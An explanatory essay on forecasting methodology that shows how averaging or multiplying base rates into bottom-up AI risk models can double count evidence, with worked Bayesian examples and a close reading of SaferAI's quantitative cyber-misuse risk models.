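# Combining base rates with bottom-up AI risk models without double counting

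## Base rates, bottom-up models and where they overlap

Forecasts of the harm AI may do, or of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually draw on both a base rate and a bottom-up model. The base rate is how often something similar has happened before. To build the model, the forecaster splits a process into parts, estimates a number for each part and combines the numbers. Many forecasters then move the model's answer partway toward the base rate. This can be sound, but if they built the model from the same history as the base rate, they count the same evidence twice.

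In an example with invented figures, an analyst wants to estimate the probability that hackers will black out part of a country's power grid next year. Such blackouts happened in two of the past twenty years, so the base rate is 10 percent. She builds a model from the number of capable groups, the attacks each group attempts in a year and the share of attacks that succeed. She takes all these inputs from the incident record, so the model also gives 10 percent. Then she asks specialists how much current AI tools would help the attackers, raises the inputs to match, and gets 25 percent. This seems high to her given the base rate, so she averages 25 percent with 10 percent and reports 17.5 percent.

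She has now used the twenty-year record twice, once to set the model's inputs and once to lower its output. The whole gap between 10 and 25 percent came from the specialists' judgement about AI. Averaging the two figures removed half of the increase they had estimated, and the record doesn't justify that, because attackers had no such tools in nearly all of those years. She may still have been right to distrust the specialists, perhaps because they tend to exaggerate, but then the size of the cut should depend on how much they exaggerate.

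Her 10 percent is a *base rate*, the frequency of an event in a set of past cases. That set, here the twenty years, is the *reference class*. A forecast that uses only the base rate and ignores the details of next year is an *outside view*. Her calculation from groups, attempts and success rates is a *bottom-up model*. The model's estimate without AI is the *baseline risk*, and the increase the specialists attribute to AI is the *uplift*. Her final cut was an *outside-view adjustment*, a change to a model's output because of a base rate or the track record of similar models. *Shared evidence* is any data or judgement on which both the model and the adjustment depend, and *double counting* is changing the forecast more than once for that evidence as if each use were new.

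The invented case resembles real practice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at the organisation SaferAI, that multiplies much the same quantities as the invented case and relies heavily on base rates for the risk without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method in nine models of cyberattack. Anyone who adjusted such a model's answer toward past attack rates would repeat the analyst's mistake.

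### Where the outside view came from

The practice of correcting a detailed forecast with a base rate goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they separated what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what they know about outcomes in similar cases. For example, a publisher considering a novel knows its author, style and plot, and roughly how novels sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on details like the plot and neglect the sales figures, so their predictions are too extreme.

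Their remedy came with arithmetic. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The editor also thinks that, given two manuscripts, they could pick the better seller 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn this into a rough measure of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and keep only that fraction of the distance from the average:

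4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor with no ability to tell good sellers from bad would have a predictability of zero, and should forecast 4,000 for every book.

Moving the editor's estimate toward the average does not double count, because the editor turned a strong impression directly into a strong sales figure without allowing for how badly impressions predict sales. Kahneman and Tversky proposed checking for this by asking the editor what share of manuscripts made a stronger impression than this one, and what share of books sell more than 12,000 copies. If the shares are about equal, the editor has made no allowance and the correction is appropriate. If the editor had already lowered the figure toward the average, the share of books would be larger than the share of manuscripts, and a second full correction would go too far.

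They also noticed that choosing the reference class is itself a problem. The editor could compare the novel with other books by the same author, with books on the same topic, or with all hardback novels. The widest class has the most data but lumps together books with little in common. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only a handful, and the new one could fall outside their range. The grid analyst faces the same choice between a few blackouts and many ordinary break-ins.

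In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he put together in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. The members privately estimated that they would finish a draft in one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done from that stage on. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. The book took another eight years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke that proves nothing about the method. It is more telling that Fox knew this history but had not connected it with the forecast, since his own estimate minutes earlier had been in line with everyone else's.

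By 1993 the approach was called the *outside view*. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the *inside view*, which bases predictions on plans and scenarios and neglects past statistics. Project planners later turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged its members to use it in addition to traditional methods (quoted in *From Nobel Prize to project management*).

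The textbook team left the history out of its estimate. A bottom-up risk model often starts from the history, and when it does, the argument for correcting it with a base rate is much weaker.

### Priors, likelihood ratios and posteriors

Probability theory makes the difference exact. The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form in odds:

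posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The *prior* is the forecaster's view before taking the new evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the view afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen (or the claim is true) than if not.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide, works through the example of screening Chinese blood donors for HIV. Roughly 1 donor in 100,000 had the virus. The test was positive for 99.7 percent of people with HIV and 0.2 percent of people without it, so a positive result is about 500 times as likely for someone with HIV as for someone without it. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 100,000 by this likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 500 to 100,000, or 1 to 200. A donor who tests positive therefore has about a 0.5 percent chance of having HIV.

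The base rate serves as the prior here, as it often does, but the two terms mean different things. Kahneman and Tversky defined base-rate data by what the information is about, and a prior by the order in which information arrives. A forecaster's prior for the next step therefore includes everything they have already taken into account, whether base rates or other information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* adds a condition that everything later depends on: the information behind the prior must not include the outcomes that the likelihood ratio will add.

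Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. *Log odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, and for the blood donor the sum is −11.5 + 6.2 = −5.3. A likelihood ratio of 500 adds 6.2 whatever the prior odds, which makes it easy to see how much each piece of evidence changes the log odds.

The pieces add up in this way only if they are independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the donor has HIV, one result would not help you predict another. Suppose the clinic sends the positive result by post and then again by email. Once the letter has arrived, the email is equally likely whether or not the donor is infected, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds zero. Now suppose the clinic instead repeats the test on the same blood. A harmless antibody that caused a false positive the first time may well do so again, so a second positive adds something, but less than another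 6.2. Forecasts that share some of their data are usually like this repeated test, and how much to subtract for the overlap is a matter of judgement.

The most common mistake is to treat a posterior as a likelihood ratio. For example, a doctor might read "1 in 200" on the donor's report, remember that HIV is very rare in this population, and lower the figure, even though it already accounts for that rarity. If HIV were not so rare, a positive result from a test this accurate would mean the donor was almost certainly infected.

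The output of a bottom-up model is usually a posterior too. The analyst's 25 percent equals odds of 1 to 3. She began at 1 to 9, and the specialists' judgement about AI multiplied the odds by three. She could properly combine only that factor of three with a base rate, and the model had already done so. Forecasters seldom publish such factors separately from the final probability, which does not show which evidence went into it.

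### What people mean by "outside view"

So far, "outside view" has meant a base rate from a reference class, but in discussions of AI the phrase has come to mean much more. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed from memory what he had heard people call the outside view in hundreds of conversations. His list includes reference class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging the results of several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to surveys or markets, distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction, and calling an intuition a prior. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines appears on both this list and his matching list for "inside view".

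Kokotajlo argues that reference class forecasting has a good reputation based on evidence, and that other procedures called "outside view" benefit from that reputation without deserving it. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of the term he encountered involved a reference class. He also objected to a popular recipe: make some outside-view estimates, add an inside-view estimate if you feel expert enough, and average them with intuitive weights. He says that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, does not advise this, and that it is not what the tournaments showed. He proposed that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the specific procedure each time.

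A later reviewer of the post thought this too absolute, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and those words remain useful. The reviewer suggested instead that people pause and ask what exactly they mean. Kokotajlo found this milder version very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept the two phrases to mark a real difference between two ways of thinking, looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. The milder version is enough for dealing with double counting if people follow it, because forecasters have to say what a correction is before anyone can tell whether it overlaps with a model.

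Suppose the grid analyst says only that 25 percent is too high "on the outside view". She could be appealing to a base rate for the event, as she was in the example, which is likely to overlap with her model because the model's inputs came from the same record. Or she could be applying a discount for model error because models of this kind have tended to overestimate. That discount is based on the past performance of models, which her inputs would not normally include, so it may be fair even if she built the model entirely from base rates.

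Or she could be deferring to other forecasters who gave lower numbers. How much she should defer to them depends on what they had read. If they worked from the same incident record, or had seen her draft, she learns little about the record from their agreement and more about how they interpret it. Their numbers are probably *all-things-considered forecasts* too, meaning final views reached after adjusting some model by judgement. They may already include a base rate and a discount for error.

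### Why AI forecasts are exposed

In some fields, forecasters would soon notice this mistake. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies of weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature, whose stated ranges contained the true value about as often as they should have. They attribute this to repetition and prompt feedback. A forecaster who counted the seasonal average twice would see day after day that temperatures were further from the average than predicted, and would learn to correct the error.

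There is no such run of results for AI catastrophes or for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can. Murray and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that data on harm directly linked to AI were too scarce to test risk models properly. They made a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound.

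Forecasters disagree about what to do when there is little history. Kokotajlo opens his post with a remark he had heard, that people can only use outside-view considerations to understand an AGI "takeoff" (a rapid climb in ability once AGI exists) because no one has ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, since a reference class is most useful when it has many members. His argument is stronger where base rates are concerned. But when records are scarce, people fall back on whatever exists, and a forecaster with only one usable record will be tempted to build the model from it and then check the model against the same record.

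Forecasts can also share people and sources. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers a critic of the group's forecasts. It cites modelling efforts like the group's own, expert surveys and the views of AI company employees as evidence for making plans that would hold up if AGI came soon. These are fair reasons to plan, but they are not fully independent evidence, because survey respondents may have read the models, modellers talk to employees, and all of them watch the same trends in AI capabilities. Kokotajlo is also a co-author of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Someone who averaged the two models as if they were separate opinions would count many of the same people's judgements twice and give weight to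 assumptions those people had since revised.

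## What counting a base rate twice does to a probability

Suppose an event has a base rate of 1 percent. The builders of a model start from that figure and add evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. With π for the prior odds and L for the likelihood ratio, the posterior odds are

πL = 1/99 × 10 = 10/99, or 9.2 percent.

A cautious reader finds 9.2 percent high for something that happens 1 percent of the time, treats its rarity as a further consideration, and multiplies by the prior odds again:

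π²L = 1/99 × 10/99 = 10/9,801, or 0.10 percent.

The reader's estimate is now a tenth of the base rate, although all the specific evidence pointed toward the event. Bayes' rule, used correctly, can't produce this result, because multiplying π by a likelihood ratio above 1 always gives more than π. So if someone says that current conditions raise a risk and then forecasts less than the base rate, they have probably counted the base rate twice.

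Counting a base rate twice multiplies the odds by the base-rate odds a second time, so the factor by which the odds are wrong depends only on the base rate. This divides the odds by 9 if the base rate is 10 percent, by 99 if it is 1 percent and by 999 if it is 0.1 percent. At 50 percent it changes nothing, because the base-rate odds are 1. Above 50 percent, it raises the forecast. With a base rate of 90 percent and a likelihood ratio of 1/10, the right answer is 47 percent and double counting gives 89 percent.

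Economists who study how people revise beliefs use a formula, due to David Grether, that has room for this mistake. As *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) sets it out, it gives the prior and the evidence separate exponents:

posterior odds = π^β × L^α.

In Bayes' rule, both exponents are 1. Someone with a β below 1 neglects the base rate, and someone with a β above 1 overweights it, as the cautious reader does with a β of 2.

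### Averaging a model with its own base rate

Few forecasters multiply by a base rate outright. More often they average, as the grid analyst did when she took the midpoint of 25 and 10 percent. *Geometric pooling* is a weighted average of log odds with weights that sum to one, which amounts to raising each forecast's odds to its weight and multiplying. With weight w on the model and 1 − w on the base rate, the result is

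(πL)^w × π^(1−w) = πL^w.

The exponents on π add up to one, so the pool counts the base rate once, whatever the weight. But pooling also weakens the model's own evidence, from L to L^w. With equal weights, the factor of 10 becomes about 3.2, which lowers the forecast from 9.2 percent to 3.1 percent.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the general reason. If every forecaster receives the same information, with likelihood ratio L, the pooled odds are multiplied by L raised to the sum of the weights. That sum is one, so the shared information counts exactly once. If only one forecaster receives the information, the exponent is that forecaster's weight alone.

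A *linear average*, the ordinary average of probabilities, also discounts the model's evidence, though less evenly. The midpoint of 9.2 and 1 percent is 5.1 percent, which keeps about 72 percent of the evidence on the log scale. The two kinds of average differ most when the forecasts are far apart. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of 0.1 percent and 50 percent, which pool geometrically to about 3 percent and have a linear average of 25 percent.

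The grid analyst's mistake was therefore milder than the cautious reader's. Multiplying in the base rate a second time would have taken her from 25 percent to 3.6 percent, which is below the base rate itself. She averaged instead, so her second use of the record only reduced the weight she gave the specialists.

Statisticians sometimes discount evidence in this way on purpose. Standard Bayesian inference assumes that the data come from one of the models being considered. Miller and Dunson (2015) point out in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* that even a small violation of this assumption can greatly change the answer. Their remedy is roughly to raise the likelihood to a fractional power. *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers* (2019) describes the same step as a way to avoid settling too confidently on a poor model.

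The discount suits a forecaster who has reason to think L is too large. Suppose the builders got the factor of 10 by multiplying two factors of 3.2, from interviews with two specialists who had both relied only on the same report. They should have counted the report once, which gives 3.1 percent, and a pool with equal weights gives the same answer. Discounting can help even when the model is sound. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) finds an advantage when data are few and the prior is centred on the true value, though the advantage usually disappears as data accumulate. AI forecasters have few data, but much of their disagreement is about whether they have a good prior.

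If the builders have already cut the specialists' figure from 100 to 10 because specialists exaggerate, a weight of one half cuts it again for the same reason. Choosing w by how much one trusts the base rate is also a mistake. Data from a million cases might establish that π is almost exactly 1 percent, but that gives no reason to think that L should be 3 instead of 10.

### Two forecasts that share only a base rate

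Now suppose two teams start from the same base rate and each adds evidence of its own, L₁ and L₂. The right answer is πL₁L₂. Multiplying the two published forecasts would include π twice, so one copy has to come out:

(πL₁)(πL₂)/π = πL₁L₂.

*The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives an example in which two doctors run different tests on a woman, Jane, and put her chance of having a disease at 70 and 60 percent. The disease affects 15 percent of the population. If both doctors have used that figure correctly, the product of their odds is 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5, and dividing by the base-rate odds of 15/85 gives odds of 19.8, or 95 percent. Without the division, the base rate is counted twice and the result is 78 percent. Averaging the two estimates gives only 65 percent. The correct answer is higher than either doctor's because each test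 alone was enough to raise Jane's chance from 15 percent to 60 or more, and she has had two.

With n forecasts, the divisor is π^(n−1). Wu, Imbiriba and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors*, derive this rule for whole probability distributions and compare it with the plain product, which counts the prior once for every forecaster. They note that the person combining the forecasts often does not know what prior went into them. If Jane had never heard the figure of 15 percent, she might use the average of the two forecasts as the prior. The rule would then give her 65 percent instead of 95. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) compares this method with others.

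The division rule also applies when combining a model's forecast with the base rate it started from. The base rate adds no evidence of its own, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. The rule therefore gives (πL)(π)/π = πL, leaving the model's forecast unchanged.

All this holds only if the remaining evidence is independent given the outcome, a condition the repeated blood test failed. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) shows that when the condition holds, the forecasts and the prior are enough to produce the best possible combination, without the evidence behind the forecasts. When it fails, as Dietrich and List warn, the combined strength of two pieces of evidence is no longer the product of their separate strengths. Suppose both teams got their factor of 10 from the same panel of specialists. The right answer is still 9.2 percent. The division rule gives odds of 100/99, or 50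 percent, because it removes the extra base rate but still counts the panel's evidence twice.

*Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) uses a broader version of the rule to combine readings from networks of sensors. It divides by the estimate based on everything two sensors have in common, whether prior or data. For the two teams, that estimate is πL, and (πL)(πL)/(πL) restores 9.2 percent. The method requires a record of where each piece of information came from, which forecasters rarely keep. An alternative is to weight forecasts using the covariance of their past errors.

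### Weights that sum to more than one

When forecasters hold separate evidence, an ordinary average is too timid. Pooling the two teams geometrically with equal weights gives π(L₁L₂)^½, which counts the base rate in full and the evidence by half. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, have this imbalance in mind when they write that the average of two forecasts "double counts the prior information". A common remedy is *extremizing*, which means pushing the average further from 50 percent. One way to do it is to let the pooling weights sum to more than one. Then

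(πL₁)^w₁ × (πL₂)^w₂ = π^(w₁+w₂) × L₁^w₁ × L₂^w₂,

and the exponent on π is the number of times the pool counts the base rate. Weights of one each restore the evidence in full, but they leave π². If two teams find no new evidence at all and both report the base rate of 1 percent, this pool returns 0.01 percent.

Even so, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that giving each of m forecasts a weight of 2/m, for a total of two, performs well on real-world data. Counting the base rate a second time does little harm when the prior is near 50 percent, because the prior odds π are then close to 1, and so is π². Good results on such questions are therefore weak evidence that these weights would work for catastrophes with a base rate of 1 percent or less.

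The cure is to count each forecast's distance from the base rate instead of from 50 percent. With b for the log odds of the base rate and m₁ and m₂ for the log odds of the two forecasts, the pool becomes

log odds = b + w₁(m₁ − b) + w₂(m₂ − b).

Now the weights apply only to the evidence, so they can sum to more than one without counting b more than once. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows that weights of one are exactly right if the forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome. Lichtendahl and colleagues likewise define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. For Phoenix, where it rains on about 10 percent of days, they treat a 40 percent forecast of rain as more extreme than a 30 percent forecast, although 40 percent is closer to one half. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, add that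 pushing forecasts away from 50 percent can worsen their calibration when the forecasters share a biased prior.

Forecasts that underuse the base rate can be easier to combine. If each of two experts includes only half of the base rate on the log scale, the product of their forecasts is (π^½L₁)(π^½L₂) = πL₁L₂, which counts the base rate once and needs no division. Kong and colleagues found that some method of combining two such experts' forecasts has almost no loss even in the worst case. No method achieves this when both experts apply Bayes' rule perfectly and the person combining their forecasts does not know the base rate.

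### When a model contains part of the base rate

Real models often fall between the extremes. The builders may have taken some inputs from the historical record and others from people who had never looked at it. A simple rule illustrates the in-between cases. Let m be the log odds of the model's output, b the log odds of the base rate, and s the share of b that is already in m. Then

corrected log odds = m + (1 − s)b.

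The rule adds whatever part of the base rate is missing. It follows from Kong and colleagues' formula for experts who use only part of the base rate. In their example, a patient tests positive on a test that is 80 percent accurate, and the correct probability is 41 percent. A doctor who says 70 percent has used about 31 percent of the base rate on the log scale, and adding the other 69 percent gives the correct 41 percent.

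In the 1 percent example, m is −2.29 and b is −4.60. The table shows how the 9.2 percent changes under different assumptions about s. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that each assumption implies for the model's own evidence.

| Share s already in the model | Amount added to the log odds | Corrected probability | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.2% | 10 |
| 0.75 | −1.15 | 3.1% | 3.2 |
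| 0.5 | −2.30 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | −3.45 | 0.32% | 0.32 |
| 0 | −4.60 | 0.10% | 0.10 |

The answer differs by a factor of ninety between the top and bottom rows, though every row uses the same model output and base rate. In this example, the model's evidence is neutral at s = 0.5 and counts against the event below that, so a forecaster who believes the evidence raises the risk has to put s above 0.5.

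The rule is only an illustration, and s is hard to estimate. Misjudging s by 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of about 1.6 at a base rate of 1 percent, and by a factor of about 2 at 0.1 percent. A single share also doesn't show where the overlap lies. For example, all of a model's attack frequencies may come from the record, but none of its success rates.

More fundamentally, the rule is limited because it takes even odds as its starting point. Log odds are zero at 50 percent, so s = 0 describes a model whose builders began at 50 percent and knew nothing about frequency, and few models begin there. Suppose the builders used a different reference class, with a base rate of 5 percent, and then applied the same factor of 10. Their output is 34 percent. Setting s to 1 leaves it there, and setting s to 0 lowers it to 0.5 percent. A forecaster who prefers the 1 percent class should replace the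 5 percent base rate with it, which gives 9.2 percent again. In log odds, that means adding b − c to the model's output, where c is the log odds of the 5 percent. Setting s to 0.64 would produce the same number, but 0.64 would not measure the share of evidence the two classes have in common.

Treating 50 percent as the neutral point also causes problems in practice. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an AI forecasting system that averages log odds over five trials and can then shrink the result toward 50 percent, which weakens the base rate along with the evidence. On 400 test questions from ForecastBench, tuning resulted in no shrinkage. When a separate calibration step applied one correction to every question, it pulled extreme forecasts too far toward the middle for sources with base rates far from 50 percent. Murphy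 addressed this by giving each source its own offset.

### Leaving the base rate out

The opposite error, ignoring the base rate, is better known, and psychologists call it *base-rate neglect*. If the base rate is 1 percent and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, the right probability is 9.2 percent, but a model's builders get 91 percent if they report the likelihood ratio as odds of ten to one. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) traces the standard demonstrations to Kahneman and Tversky's prediction studies of 1973 and Maya Bar-Hillel's work on the cab problem in 1980, and notes that Jonathan Koehler disputed in 1996 that the error is universal.

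In Grether's terms, base-rate neglect means that β, the exponent on the prior, is below 1. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimates average exponents of 0.68 for the prior and 2.2 for the evidence among participants in an experiment. If those values carried over to the 1 percent example, people would answer about 87 percent, mostly because they overreact to the evidence. But individuals differ a great deal. In an experiment by Kong and colleagues, some participants ignored the base rate, some came close to Bayes' rule, and some gave the base rate too much weight or just repeated it.

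Results like these may be one reason forecasters apply a base rate whenever a number looks high. But the participants were making a single judgement in their heads, not building a model from a record. The experiments justify checking that a model includes the base rate, but not adding it by default.

### Which error costs more when the overlap is unknown

Sometimes nobody can find out what went into a model. Suppose its output is 9.2 percent, and the forecaster knows only that it includes either all of the 1 percent base rate or none of it. If the output already includes the base rate, 9.2 percent is right, and applying the base rate again wrongly lowers the forecast to 0.10 percent. If it doesn't, 0.10 percent is right, and leaving the forecast at 9.2 percent is wrong. Each error gives one of these two numbers when the other is right, so which error is worse depends on the scoring method.

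*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares two common scores for rare events. The Brier score penalises the squared gap between forecast and outcome. On average it treats a forecast that is too low like one that is too high by the same amount, so it penalises counting the base rate twice and leaving it out equally. The logarithmic score responds to relative differences, so it heavily penalises forecasts that treat a real danger as nearly impossible. Its average penalty is 0.33 for counting the base rate twice and 0.09 for leaving it out. A forecaster who cares about the logarithmic score and has to choose between the two probabilities should apply the base rate only if at least 78 percent sure that the model lacks it.

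Serafini and colleagues argue that the choice of score should depend on how the forecast will be used. They point out that for a rare event, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. That seems a poor standard for warnings of a catastrophe, and the logarithmic score seems better.

If the model seems equally likely to contain all of the base rate or none of it, the best forecast under either score is the linear average of the two answers, 4.6 percent. Setting s to 0.5 instead would give 1.0 percent, which is the right forecast only when the model is known to contain half of the base rate.

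Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured a similar trade-off for repeated reports. They simulated a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each gave three reports. Each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. They varied how closely reports from the same source depended on each other, and compared two simple rules by their average squared distance from the exact answer.

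| Correlation between reports from one source | Count one report per source | Count all six as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0447 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0235 | 0.0092 |
| 0.6 | 0.0117 | 0.0209 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0296 |

In this setup, counting three agreeing reports as one has a larger worst-case error than counting them as three independent reports. At a moderate correlation of 0.3, the three are still worth 1.7 independent reports.

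Shao and colleagues also gave the reports to language models and stated in the prompt how dependent the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact answers without further instruction. When they were also told to count each source only once, they followed the instruction, and their squared error rose by 0.044 when the reports were independent. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight without the instruction. Adding it made Haiku's answers worse when the reports were independent and better, by about the same amount, when they were copies.

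## How historical rates get into bottom-up AI risk models

To judge how much of a base rate a model already contains, a forecaster has to look at how its builders made it. SaferAI's models are a useful case because the team published both its method and the results of using it. In the method of Murray and colleagues, the expected harm per year from one kind of cyberattack is the product of four factors:

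expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success.

As an invented example, suppose 50 criminal groups each attack 20 targets a year, succeed 4 percent of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success. The expected harm is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 60, the targets per group to 25, the success rate to 5 percent and the damage per success to $600,000. No factor rises by more than a quarter, but expected harm rises to $45 million a year, 2.25 times as much.

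If the first four figures came from past attacks, only the factor of 2.25 adds new information, like the specialists' factor of three in the power grid example. Someone who finds $45 million too high needs a reason to doubt the people who estimated that factor.

### Where the history comes in

The method has six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, break each one into factors, and estimate each factor for attackers without AI. They then choose indicators of AI ability, in practice benchmark scores, and ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI with a given score. Finally, they combine the answers in a simulation that draws random values from the experts' ranges. Historical information can affect the result in several ways.

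| Stage | What comes from the past | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing scenarios | Which attacks have been common | Which risks the model covers |
| Setting the baseline | Past frequencies and case studies | All four factors without AI |
| Reviewing the baseline | A specialist's knowledge of earlier incidents | Any value the specialist finds implausible |
| Estimating uplift | Base rates and similar cases shown to the experts | The factors with AI |
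| Skipping some estimates | Baseline probabilities of 85 percent or more | Steps that keep the same value with AI |
| Reviewing uplift | A specialist's sense of what is realistic | Which uplift estimates look suspect |

Historical rates can enter a model through the choice of scenarios, which is easy to overlook. Murray and colleagues' example has 560 possible combinations of attacker type, target type and method. The team modelled nine, favouring attacks that had been common and dropping ones it thought unrealistic. Murray and colleagues accept that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, and think it may be justified for a forecast of the next twelve months. Discounting the result because unprecedented attacks seldom happen would then make little sense, since the team had mostly left such attacks out.

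For the baseline, Murray and colleagues used figures from the security press, government agencies, police, and companies that sell security products and advice. Where they had no overall figures, they generalised from case studies. Data on how often each step of an attack succeeds are rare, because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. The team warns that the source material for several of its estimates is weak. Much of the baseline is therefore judgement, and a reliable figure for total losses could still add information.

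Before experts estimate uplift, they see the baseline, incident reports and similar past cases. An expert who learns that a step succeeds 50 percent of the time without AI, and then estimates 60 percent with it, has already taken that history into account. However, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* mentions one expert who apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower.

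### What a reviewer adds

At least one specialist reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted the suggested changes. To test the review, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent it to a reviewer. They had raised the first probability from 50 to 85 percent, and he suggested 60. He found the second, which they had raised from 70 to 90 percent, a little high. When he saw the third, which they had cut from 90 to 25 percent, he replied that he did not expect that step of the attack to hold attackers up much.

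Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. The evidence is thin, because they tested only one person and had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. Their log covers only the three altered steps, so it doesn't show whether he objected to genuine values just as readily. His answer of 60 percent is also above the team's original 50, which could mean the false 85 influenced him. The team names such anchoring as a risk whenever reviewers start from a finished model.

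Even very good specialist reviewers learn what is plausible largely from the same incidents and industry reports that the modellers read. Their approval makes a careless mistake less likely, but it is not independent evidence about past attacks.

### Nine scenarios and nine experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a *Delphi study*, in which people make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. The experts worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. It has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. For the other eight models, the team got estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, by instructing it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists.

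In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. No single factor accounted for the increases across the scenarios. The team calls these results illustrative and warns against reading them as forecasts. It also kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a real difference, so we can infer little about cyberattacks in general from the seven increases.

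The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The language model's written reasons were that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or cause them extra trouble. The team also found a statistical cause, which was that the language model often replaced very lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more even ones.

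This matters because of how the team calculated averages. For quantities such as damage, it used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the baseline runs from 1 to 20 and the most likely value is 2, the mean is 4.8. Reducing the top of the range to 5 lowers the mean to 2.3, even with the same most likely value. Some of the apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios may come from dropping the rare, expensive attacks in the baseline. If so, the model contains less of the historical record than its design suggests, and restoring the missing part would not be double counting.

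### Why five simulated experts are not five sources

The five simulated specialists are all the same language model, given different job descriptions but the same baseline and nearly the same instructions. If some kind of attack succeeds more often in the model's training data than in reality, all five are likely to overestimate its success rate. Averaging their answers reduces random variation but doesn't remove this shared error.

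Their answers varied less than those of the human experts, which the team notes could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity. Treating the narrow spread as a sign of certainty means counting one source up to five times. The right weight for these answers depends on how closely their errors are related.

The instructions also include something close to an outside-view adjustment. In their published prompts, Murray and colleagues tell the language model that "Historically you have been overconfident". They also instruct it to compare its estimate with the baseline, as both a ratio and a difference, and to check whether the result fits real-world expectations. A reader who then lowers the estimate for overconfidence, or because it is far above the baseline, makes a correction that the instructions already called for.

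Some evidence suggests that these estimates are already low. On the one risk model that both groups worked on, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts may be wrong, but cutting all nine results because "experts exaggerate what AI can do" would apply a criticism of people to eight risk models that used a more cautious language model.

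### Double counting inside an attack

The team took care to avoid a different kind of double counting. It models an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and multiplies their probabilities. If defenders detect and stop 30 percent of attacks and nothing else goes wrong, the probability of success is 70 percent. Allowing for detection in two steps would count the same failures twice and give 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent.

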